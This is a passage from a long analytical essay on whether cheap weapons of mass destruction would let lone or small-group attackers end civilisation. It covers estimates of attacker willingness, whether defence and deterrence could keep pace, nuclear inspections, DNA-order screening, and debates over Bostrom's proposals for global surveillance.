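
Both estimates are very rough, and it isn't clear which is the better guide. Airlines screen their pilots, so the general population might be more dangerous. But a suicidal pilot needs no preparation and may hardly think about the passengers, while a gunman has to plan and then shoot people he can see. Using a nuclear bomb might resemble either. If a billion people could buy one, the pilots' rate would mean about 700 attacks a year, enough to kill 1.2 billion people in 17 years. The gunmen's rate would mean 25 attacks a year, which would take 480 years to kill as many people.

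Biological weapons have been used much less often. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 involved them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite separate counts of 42 bioterrorism incidents over about four decades and 24 biological crimes over 25 years, many of which were hoaxes or threats. The only deadly bioterrorism incident was the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people.

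The denominator for P should include only people who had a practical way to carry out a biological attack. Dividing one attack a year by several billion adults would put P far below one in a billion, but nearly all those adults lacked the means, and some might have tried if it had been easy. The anthrax letters give a small reason for caution, because the FBI concluded that the sender was an Army scientist who worked with anthrax, one of the very few people who could easily carry out such an attack.

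Another approach uses the sizes of past attacks. Researchers have found that deaths from terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. For chemical and biological terrorism, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use an exponent of 0.5, so the chance that an attack kills at least x people is x^(−0.5). Attacks that kill at least 100 times as many people are therefore ten times rarer. About one attack in 35,000 would kill 1.2 billion people or more, so at one attack a year, this would happen about once every 35,000 years on average.

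The wait depends heavily on the exponent. It would be about 4,300 years with an exponent of 0.4 and about 280,000 with 0.6. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, when most kill nobody, and this raises the estimated danger. For the estimate to be right, the same curve must hold from five deaths, the most in the incidents just described, to 1.2 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this a naive extrapolation and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many factors of ten. It leaves out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons much easier to build.

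Most attacks kill few people, but the data don't show whether the attackers wanted to kill only a few or could not kill more. This is a more basic problem with using this curve to estimate P, because a cheap weapon would change little in the first case but could turn many small attacks into enormous ones in the second.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Even if P were the same for everyone, some people would be much more likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether the greater biological danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the few with many. In their model, an actor must complete a series of independent steps between forming the intention and releasing an organism. Actors with more resources are more likely to complete each step, but there are far fewer of them.

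They find that if an attack did happen, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors outnumber powerful ones. To see why, suppose a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing each step, ten powerful actors each have a 90 per cent chance, and all of them try.

| Steps required | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
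| 1 | 100,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3.5 |

Strong actors are the likelier culprits when there are six or more steps, and weak actors when there are five or fewer. Going from five steps to three makes weak actors a hundred times more dangerous but barely changes what strong ones can do. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of steps falls. This is a good reason to watch tools that remove whole steps, such as services that do laboratory work for a customer. The removal of steps also fits Amodei's fear better than a simple fall in price does.

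The model is theoretical, and it estimates who would probably be responsible for an attack, not how likely an attack is. Sandberg and Nelson add that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds. Montague takes up this point in a preprint, *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023). He argues that one step is so much harder than the rest that only a well-resourced actor who deliberately set out to do harm could develop a catastrophic pathogen. If he is right, E is closer to the number of large state programmes than to the number of geneticists, and accidents and loners can be left out of the calculation. He says that empirical data are lacking, so his conclusion depends on a theoretical judgement about that step.

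### What the record can rule out

Righetti makes the most direct attempt to quantify willingness, estimating that each year about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus for an attack, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million others. By his estimates, the most skilled group is also the most likely to try, which seems to contradict Amodei's view that long training and murderous intent rarely go together. But the two may be compatible, because a biologist who wants to kill people is more likely than anyone else to think of using a virus.

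If all of Righetti's 89,000 able people had the highest of these rates, there would be an attempt about every 37 years, compared with about every 1,100 years at the lowest rate. He used case studies, comparisons with other crimes and interviews, but says that any such assessment relies heavily on subjective judgement. Six subject experts and five practised forecasters who reviewed the work reached broadly similar estimates, also with wide ranges. Their agreement is mildly reassuring about his judgement, but they worked from the same thin record.

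That record could hardly settle the matter even if all of Sotos's 180,000 authors had been able to end civilisation for the past ten years. Nobody did, so the decade would provide 1.8 million person-years without a catastrophe. The chance of that happening would be 17 per cent if P were one in a million, 84 per cent if it were one in ten million, and almost 100 per cent if it were one in a billion. The decade would therefore be modest evidence against the highest value and would barely help distinguish between the other two. To be 95 per cent confident that P was below one in a billion, we would have to observe a group of this size for about 17,000 years without a catastrophe.

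Probably none of those authors has had the ability, so their restraint is not evidence. The closest real sample of people who have had it is the leaders of nuclear states. They have held nuclear weapons for about 500 leader-years since the bombing of Nagasaki, and none has used one in war. By the same statistical test, that shows only that the chance of a leader using one in a given year is probably below 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 in a million. Leaders also have countries to lose, so they may be much easier to deter than a loner with a grievance.

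Someone who thought P was equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion should calculate the chance of survival at each value and average the two, rather than pick a value in between and read off a median. If 180,000 people could end civilisation, it would almost certainly fall within a century at the higher value and would have a 98 per cent chance of surviving at the lower one. The average is about 49 per cent, and nearly all the uncertainty is about which value is right.

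## Whether defence and deterrence could keep pace

Civilisation could survive many willing attackers if most of their attacks failed, or if fear of retaliation kept them from trying. A defence that stopped nine attacks in ten would multiply Sotos's median survival time by ten, just as a tenfold fall in P would. Optimists expect defences to do at least this well, because the knowledge that makes weapons cheaper also helps people defend against them.

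### A friendly world

Nielsen calls the optimists' position the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. On this view, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He deliberately did not define it as the negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, which leaves room for views in between, such as an even chance that the capabilities will appear. Both hypotheses could also be true, because a technology that killed a fifth of humanity without ending civilisation would count as devastation under Bostrom's hypothesis, while Nielsen's concerns only the end of civilisation.

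The best argument for a friendly world is Nielsen's point that a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it, as the history of fire shows. In 1666 a fire that began in a bakery destroyed about 13,000 houses in London. Matches now cost almost nothing, and plenty of people have grudges, yet a lone arsonist in peacetime almost never burns down a modern city. Builders switched to brick and stone, and cities added hydrants and professional firefighters, which reduced the harm that one fire could do.

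But an arsonist relies on fuel in the city, and builders can remove much of it. That wouldn't work against a nuclear bomb, which carries its own energy. Fire defences can also be overwhelmed, as they were in the Second World War when fleets of bombers started more fires in Hamburg and Tokyo than any brigade could fight. A city that copes well with one arsonist may not cope with thousands of attacks at once.

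Nielsen believed in a friendly world for most of his life. He thought people should pursue science aggressively and restrict only obviously harmful products, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. He still thinks this made sense when even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but the past century of science has made him doubt that it will always make sense. He complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the friendly world as obvious and never argue for it.

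### Hanson's reply to Bostrom

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (November 2018), Robin Hanson objected to Bostrom's argument that nobody has shown a trend towards small groups doing more harm. He also included remarks by two other people that suggest there is no such trend. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, wrote in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg had plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle came out about equal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

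Sandberg's comparison is good evidence that killing on a huge scale has so far required a large organisation. It is much weaker evidence about pathogens and software, which copy themselves once a small team has made the first one. Kelly's claim is plausible as an account of what loners have done, since an ancient arsonist could burn a wooden town, but it is not a reason to expect the same in future.

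Hanson also worries about the dangers of stronger governance. Bostrom describes what it could prevent but says almost nothing about its downsides, and Hanson thinks these may include extreme scenarios too. Lawyers warn against writing law around extreme cases, and Hanson thinks the same applies to policy for the far future. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's remedies, but it doesn't make the original danger any smaller, since a threat can be real even if every known remedy is worse.

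### Deutsch and the growth of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch is the most thorough optimist. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge" and that reason and science can supply it. On this view a cheap bomb would be one more problem, and people can solve any problem unless the solution would violate the laws of physics. Solving it would create new problems to solve in turn.

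Deutsch thinks nobody can know in advance which field will contain the answer. He told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that nobody in 1900 would have looked to the uranium atom for a plentiful source of electricity. A society that closed every field of research it thought dangerous might therefore close the one that held its best defence. But uranium also made the atomic bomb possible, so unexpected knowledge can help attackers as well as defenders.

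Deutsch believes that bad actors put civilisation in serious danger, but he thinks they are rare. He guesses that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That is about 80 people worldwide, compared with the 8,000 implied by Bostrom's one in a million. If each of the 80 destroyed a city and killed 100,000 people, 8 million would die, which is horrifying but only 1/150 of Bostrom's threshold. If each could release a pathogen that killed billions, one of them would be enough to exceed it. Deutsch's guess may also leave out people who would be dangerous if they had better weapons.

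Whether defence can keep pace depends mainly on whether defenders learn faster than attackers. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a critical commentary, says Deutsch gives no argument that they do, and suggests he may be assuming that good people make faster progress because they are good. His own work contains a better argument. He credits the success of modern societies to "traditions of criticism", which let people find and correct mistakes. Violent cults tend to lack these traditions. Aum Shinrikyo kept spraying harmless liquid partly because its members were bad at noticing that their ideas didn't work.

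This argument is strong for weapons that attackers have to invent themselves, but much weaker for weapons they can copy from the open society's own research. Defenders might know a thousand times more about viruses than an attacker and still lose, if the attacker needed only a little of that knowledge and the defenders needed a cure that nobody had found. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who shares much of Deutsch's optimism, was less sure in the same conversation. Asked about malevolent actors, he brought up engineered viruses and suitcase bombs and said "I think we don't know the answer".

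### Deterrence needs an address

Cowen gave no reason when he told Patel that a world of $50,000 bombs "might be more stable than we think". Deterrence is the likeliest one. Suppose an attack is worth G to the attacker, retaliation would cost them L, and the chance that the victim can identify and reach them is q. A rational attacker holds back if:

q × L > G

For a government that launches a missile, q is close to 1, because radar and satellites show where the missile came from, and L includes the loss of its own cities. Other attackers can make q small by staying anonymous. For the attackers Bostrom considers beyond deterrence, L is close to zero, so identifying them more reliably would make little difference.

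The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the classic case for nuclear deterrence in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that leaders start ordinary wars because they can hope to win with bearable losses. They can't hope for that against a nuclear-armed state, since they might lose several cities even if their attack succeeded. A small arsenal is enough to deter them, because an attacker can never be sure of destroying every warhead. Waltz expected new nuclear states to become as cautious as the old ones had, so he thought a gradual spread of the weapons could make relations between states more stable.

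His best-known critic, Scott Sagan, replied that military organisations have accidents and do not always do what a rational leader would want. The record is encouraging but hard to interpret. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war, though India and Pakistan fought a limited one in 1999. Mueller thinks a third world war was unlikely even without nuclear weapons. *Notes on Atomic Obsession*, a commentary on his book, finds this too confident, because everyone had seen the devastation of the First World War and the Second still followed.

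Even if Waltz was right about states, his argument does not carry over to anonymous individuals. Pakistan's bombs may deter India, which has territory it can't move and a government that wants to go on governing. A private citizen's bomb can't deter an attacker whom nobody has identified or located, and who may have nothing to lose. The number of actors matters too. If deterrence failed on one actor in 10,000, it would probably still hold among nine states, but among a billion bomb owners it would leave 100,000 people undeterred.

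Deterrence would still be useful in Cowen's world. It could restrain extortionists, and it could discourage states from selling bombs to terrorists, since investigators might trace the material back to them. But cheap weapons made from common materials would be much harder to trace, and biological attacks are already hard to trace. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to name the man it held responsible.

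*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* suggests another reason easy attack might be less bad than it sounds. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage rather than a large one. When attack has a moderate advantage, states must arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that still happen are large. When it has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller. This offers little reassurance about nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war can end within hours and still destroy both sides' cities.

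### What happens when both sides invest more

Cheaper technology usually gives both attackers and defenders more resources. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine who benefits when both sides increase their investment together. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to cause harm compared with how hard it is to prevent or withstand it. They argue that the balance often favours attackers as investment starts to grow and defenders once investment is high enough.

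For example, if a defender can afford to wall off only half of a border, an attacker can walk around the end of the wall. Doubling the wall's length closes the gap, which makes the wall far more than twice as effective.

Their worked case concerns software flaws that the defender has not yet found. Suppose a program has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. An attacker who invests A against a defender who invests D can expect this many usable flaws:

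min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share the defender has missed. The third column below shows the result for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column, a further calculation from the same assumptions, shows the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw if each side finds exactly the expected number.

| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
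|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

More investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, because the attacker finds few flaws that the defender has missed. But an attacker who needs only one way in is as well off at nine units of investment as at one, and to stop such an attacker the defender has to find practically every flaw.

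The model assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides used the same tool and found the same flaws, the defender would do much better, because it could repair the flaws the attacker found. If programmers added flaws faster than the defender found them, the defender might never reach the bottom row.

Missile defence is an exception to the pattern, because growth on both sides produces more hits. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors means 2 hits on average, and 1,000 against 1,000 means 200. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the sky to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

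### A bomb, a pathogen and a program

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to future work, but their reasoning suggests that defenders must be able to afford to cover nearly every route of attack. That is much easier if they can copy a defence as cheaply as attackers can copy an attack.

| Threat | What attackers can copy cheaply | What defenders can copy cheaply | What defenders must pay for each time |
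|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed nuclear weapon | The design, but not the fissile material | Designs for detectors | Equipment and staff at every port, road and city |
| Engineered pathogen | The organism, which copies itself | The design of a vaccine or drug | Doses, and people to give them |
| Software attack | The whole program | The whole repair | Testing and installing it on each system |

**A concealed nuclear weapon** is the worst case for defenders at the target. When a senator asked Oppenheimer what instrument could find an atomic bomb hidden in a city, he is said to have answered "a screwdriver", meaning that someone would have to open every crate. Detectors have improved since then, but a detector in one city doesn't protect another. Governments get more protection for their money by guarding fissile material at the few places that produce or store it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms,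 they can cover nearly every point at the source, which they can't do at the target. If a bomb cost $50,000, this advantage would probably disappear, because there would be too many sources to watch.

It is harder to predict whether defences could keep pace with **an engineered pathogen**. Laboratories can send a vaccine's design round the world in seconds, but factories must make billions of doses while the disease spreads. If a vaccine took 100 days and infections doubled every four days from a single case, about 33 million infections would occur before it was ready. If masks, clean air and caution lengthened the doubling time to eight days, there would be fewer than 6,000. Measures that work against any airborne disease are therefore valuable even if they are far from perfect, and unlike a vaccine they can be in place before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

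The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. If finding a cure is harder than designing the agent, more knowledge does not guarantee a defence.

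Nielsen makes a good argument for the optimists' side, that people who understand a threat may know little about the defences against it because these come from another field. He has noticed that some climate scientists, for example, know little about removing carbon from the air. He also mentions more ambitious protections, including vaccines made in real time and cities hardened like the most secure laboratories. But he is very uneasy that such solutions give more power to the people who build and control the technology.

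**Software attacks** give defenders their best chance, because a repair costs as little to copy as an attack does. Getting everybody to install the repair is the expensive part. A hospital may run old equipment whose maker has gone out of business, or be unable to switch a machine off for testing. Defenders can also keep backups, which cost more but make a break-in less useful without requiring defenders to find every flaw.

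### Fewer nuclear states than people feared

Optimists' favourite historical example is nuclear weapons, which spread more slowly than John F. Kennedy feared. In a televised debate in October 1960, he said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, but only five did. In March 1963, as president, he warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have the weapons in the 1970s. At the end of that decade about six had them, and India had tested a device.

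Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

Kennedy's figures were partly a warning about a danger he wanted to prevent. The warning may have helped to prevent it, since governments went on to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the United States pressed several allies to abandon their programmes. Still, the gap between his figures and the nine countries that have nuclear weapons is large, and a lack of ability elsewhere can't explain it. Japan, Germany and Sweden have had the industry and the money to build a bomb for decades, and many states that could have afforded nuclear weapons decided they were better off without them.

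The restraint states have shown over nuclear weapons is good evidence against the idea that everyone who can get a terrible weapon will, but these weapons never became cheap. A state that wanted one had to spend billions, hide large buildings or defy inspectors, and risk sanctions or an attack on its factories. Nobody has seen how many states would hold back if a nuclear bomb cost as much as a tank, let alone how many individuals would if it cost as much as a car. The high cost also made restraint easier, because each government could be fairly confident of spotting a neighbour's programme before it succeeded.

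### Who gains from AI in software

Software is a better test of what happens when attacks are cheap. For decades, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get free hacking tools, and the damage has been expensive but far from devastating. That supports the optimists, though a single attack has usually done limited harm, and many attackers want money and so need victims who can still pay.

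AI could change this by making both attack and defence much cheaper. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated tools for finding software flaws ambiguous. They think these tools would favour defenders in the long term if defenders could use them to find the great majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

Speed matters as well as coverage. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) studies intruders who must get past a series of defences before an alarm stops them. If there are ten layers, and at each one the intruder is as likely to get past as to be stopped, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. If defenders doubled their speed relative to attackers, the alarm would come first two times in three at each layer, and only one attempt in about 59,000 would succeed. If defenders fell to half the attackers' speed, about one in 58 would. In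 this example, doubling defenders' relative speed could therefore offset a roughly 58-fold increase in the number of attacks.

The paper does not predict which side AI will speed up more. Many steps on both sides are already fast. Defenders can slow things down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking accounts. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

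Defenders also have to use the protections available to them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new protections. It points out that greater investment on both sides can favour defence only if companies actually invest. If attackers invest something and a company invests nothing, the attackers gain. A small water company could therefore become much easier to attack in the same year that a large technology firm became much safer.

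*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether asking which side the balance favours is useful, partly because people use the term for spending, damage, difficulty and several other things. It recommends pushing the balance further towards defence, whatever the answer. That is sensible advice for someone designing a security programme, but anyone who wants to know whether civilisation could live with cheap weapons needs to know which way the balance is moving.

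The evidence so far does not settle whether defence and deterrence could keep pace. The most recent tests, such as the September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, measure what a model can attack, not how quickly defenders with the same model could respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many questions about steering the balance towards safety remain open. It also includes a survey of 409 people in 57 countries about how prepared they think their countries are for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but their opinions are much weaker evidence than a record of failed attacks would be.

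A few years of data on actual losses would be much more informative. If attack tools kept getting cheaper while serious breaches became rarer, including at small hospitals and water companies, the data would strongly support the optimists. Their case would be stronger still if the time organisations took to install a repair fell faster than the time attackers took to exploit the flaw. If well-funded firms became safer while breaches elsewhere multiplied, or if the same flaws stayed open for months after AI had found them, the evidence would favour the pessimists, even if every flaw had a perfect repair.

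## What each view would have governments do

Some of the proposed remedies would take decades to set up, so governments have to act before they know whether defences will keep pace with attacks. What they should do depends on where they think the danger comes from.

| If the main danger is | Governments would | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap energy | Tax or ration energy | Nearly everyone |
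| Knowledge and intelligence | Restrict research, publication and AI models | Researchers, and people who would benefit from their work |
| A low cost of destructive capability | Guard whatever an attacker finds hardest to get | The industries that use it |
| A fragile society | Pay for backups and spare capacity, as Manheim recommends | Taxpayers and customers |
| Attackers whom nothing deters | Watch people closely enough to stop them in time | Everyone, in lost privacy |

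Restricting energy is the easiest of these to rule out. The world uses about 30 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so a tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost people about $1.5 trillion a year if they didn't cut back. It would add only $2.50 to the price of a unit of centrifuge enrichment, which was $92 in 2022. Cowen doesn't propose anything like this.

Bostrom's narrower suggestion is to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers. He argues that any method that uses less energy or fits in a smaller building makes it easier to build a bomb, and that slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for this. He would like enrichment to become harder and more expensive.

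Knowledge is harder to control than uranium because people can copy it, and Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, since other people can rediscover whatever the censor hides. Secrecy also keeps information from researchers who might have used it to build a defence. AI falls somewhere between uranium and knowledge. Training the most advanced models takes scarce computer chips, which governments can count, but a finished model is a file that people can copy.

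### Inspecting fissile material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, has the longest record of any control on materials. It recognises five nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear material.

The inspections work a little like a bank audit. Plant operators report what they hold, and inspectors check the reports with their own measurements:

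missing material = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock

If more material is missing than measurement error can explain, someone may have taken it. Losses are harder to detect at bigger plants. If measurements were accurate to 1 per cent, a plant that handled 1,000 units of material a year could lose 10 without anyone being sure. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

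No country is known to have made a bomb from material that inspectors were monitoring. The failures have involved secret sites and countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then agreed on stronger inspection powers, but each country can choose whether to accept them. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

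The treaty does less to stop small groups directly. Inspectors can notice that material is missing, but each country is responsible for guarding its own. The inspections also don't cover the military stocks of the recognised nuclear powers, which hold most of the world's highly enriched uranium. The treaty probably helps against terrorism mainly by limiting the number of places where a group could steal or buy what it needs.

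Cowen's claim on Conversations with Tyler that the treaty will fail once the cost is low is plausible given how inspections work. Inspectors who audit nuclear material can check only declared stocks, and if a small, cheap machine could enrich uranium in any warehouse, there would be far too many warehouses to search. Nielsen thought the treaty's failure was "many decades away", but neither of them gave evidence for a date. Centrifuges have already made enrichment easier for many states, and most have stayed in the treaty, so cost is evidently not the only thing keeping them in it. Cost matters much more for private buyers, who have made no promises to anyone, than for states, which have neighbours and allies to consider.

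### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company that makes it for them. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Like uranium inspections, screening focuses on something that many projects need and relatively few suppliers make, and it puts little burden on honest researchers.

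Many of the largest DNA synthesis companies have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the White House published a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. At that point the United States relied on funding conditions and voluntary practice, and no general law required every seller to screen every order.

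Gaps in screening matter because a determined attacker would look for a company that doesn't screen its orders, even if 95 per cent of companies did. Organisms reproduce, so one failure of screening could do more harm than the theft of a little uranium. Some laboratories also have machines that make DNA on the premises. Bostrom proposed in 2019 that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA as a service, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine.

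Still, screening adds another obstacle for attackers, which most hinders those with few resources. Bostrom also suggests background checks on staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of equipment and better protection for whistleblowers. He thinks staff checks could make a real difference in the first few years of a dangerous technique, when only specialists in a particular kind of laboratory can use it. That would give governments time to prepare more lasting measures.

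### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks such measures are worthwhile but protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. He argues that general protection against black balls requires much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

To illustrate such policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can see them. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If someone seems to be acting suspiciously, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can question the wearer, or send the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuses.

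Bostrom calculates that if surveillance cost $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks it might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

How reliable the system must be depends on the weapon. If the police stopped 99 per cent of 8,000 attackers, civilisation could survive the other 80 as long as each had only a bomb that could destroy one city. If each attacker had a pathogen that could kill billions, the police would have to stop all 8,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of doing that, their chance of missing any one attacker could be no more than about one in 800,000.

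False alarms would be a problem too. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million people while looking for 8,000 attackers. Bostrom expects that after bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, and keeping the number even that low would require software that wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000.

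He says surveillance can work only if preparing an attack takes long enough for the police to respond, and if the police can see the preparations and tell them apart from innocent behaviour. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. The system could stay mostly unused until an emergency. Its designers could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used it, and let each official see only the information they needed.

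Bostrom thinks a government may have to build the surveillance system before it knows of a specific threat. The system would take years to build, but a blogger might explain how to kill millions with a laboratory's result only a week after it was published. Cowen told Patel that the American government would probably do very little about AI until an incident made headlines, and would then overreact. If governments treated other dangers the same way, they would build their surveillance systems in a panic. Bostrom suggests that building a system carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by making a worse system unnecessary.

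### Binding states

Surveillance at home doesn't stop a government from attacking another country, and it fails if some countries refuse to take part. Bostrom argues that if a pathogen could kill billions, a state that rejected surveillance out of respect for privacy would endanger everybody, much as a failed state does when it shelters pirates. An effective global authority could force such a state to comply. To prevent a nuclear first strike, the authority could have every nuclear weapon dismantled and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt one, or it could keep its own arsenal.

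The Cold War is a discouraging precedent. Both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom says they could have saved more than $10 trillion by scrapping all or most of their warheads. After decades of effort they achieved only limited disarmament. A worse danger might make governments more willing to agree, but it could also give them more reason to cheat.

Nielsen is a little more hopeful. He thinks the League of Nations and the United Nations fell far short of what people wanted from them, but may prove useful prototypes over the next few centuries. He doubts that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, would have been possible without the United Nations. But it is much harder to offer a frightened government a substitute for its weapons than it was for industry to replace those chemicals.

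### The danger from governments themselves

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance and world government could have terrible results. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone else. People who thought everything they said was on the record might become bland and cautious. If people with a harmful ideology took control of a world government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and no rival country would exist to show that another system worked better.

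*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and rejects the panopticon even if survival is all that matters. It argues that a state able to watch everyone would not need to stop a pandemic to stay rich and powerful, and might even start one to keep its position. History strongly supports this objection. Governments made every nuclear weapon that exists, and the famine caused by Mao's policies between 1959 and 1961 killed tens of millions of people, while Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13. Surveillance that eliminated the danger from small groups could still make the world less safe if it made governments even slightly more likely to commit atrocities on the scale of that famine.

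The essay also warns that restrictions would sacrifice useful inventions. Predicting which technologies will do harm is hard, and getting governments to act sensibly on the prediction is harder. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, for instance, but almost every country pays them because they benefit a small, politically active group. The author would leave most decisions to individuals, so that when some people make a mistake, others will have chosen differently. This works well for ordinary mistakes but badly for one that kills everyone, including the people who chose differently.

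Some readers replied that the essay misreads Bostrom, who analyses these remedies without saying that their benefits outweigh their harms. The author pointed to a summary of policy implications at the start of the article, where Bostrom writes that to cope with certain inventions civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The two positions are compatible. Bostrom says that surveillance is necessary for general protection against such inventions and that this is a considerable reason to want it, but he also says explicitly that he has not weighed it against the reasons not to want it.

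The more important disagreement is about whether surveillance is necessary. The essay's author thinks that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also defeat a deadly pathogen. A critic answered that if they could, the pathogen wouldn't be a black ball. This is true by definition, but it makes the case for watching everyone depend on whether any black ball exists, which nobody knows.

An essay in Aeon objects to Bostrom's future on different grounds. It contrasts the novelist Toni Morrison, who affirmed human life while recording some of its worst cruelty, with a "highly controlled surveillance world order" built around fear of what people might do. Someone who shares this objection may accept everything Bostrom says about the risk and still think that reducing it does not justify making people live under constant watch.

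### Huemer's problem

In *The case for tyranny* (2020), the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer wrote that he had recently come across an important argument against liberty that was hard to answer. The argument is that as technology advances, more people may become able to destroy the world, and a free society can't reliably stop them all. Huemer thought this supported "a pretty intrusive state", though he said he chose the title to attract readers and was not defending concentration camps or a ban on criticising the government. One possibility he considered was watching everyone closely at all times, especially government officials. He asked readers to suggest something better.

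The replies in *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, an online discussion, mostly attack the remedy. One commenter says that total monitoring would create a single point of failure, that rulers who answered to nobody would have bad incentives, and that controlling everyone would be extremely difficult. The commenter also thinks that putting a superintelligent AI in charge would be the same remedy with more technology. These are good reasons to fear an intrusive state, but they don't give a free society a way to stop the attackers. According to the discussion, when Patel asked Huemer about Bostrom's hypothesis in 2021, he called it "the strongest argument for a strong state" and had no answer that satisfied him.

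### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen thinks Bostrom's freedom tags and freedom officers are Orwellian, and suspects there are other solutions. But he also wonders whether anyone could design surveillance that made people freer, an idea he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provably" he means with very strong safeguards, including mathematical proofs where possible.

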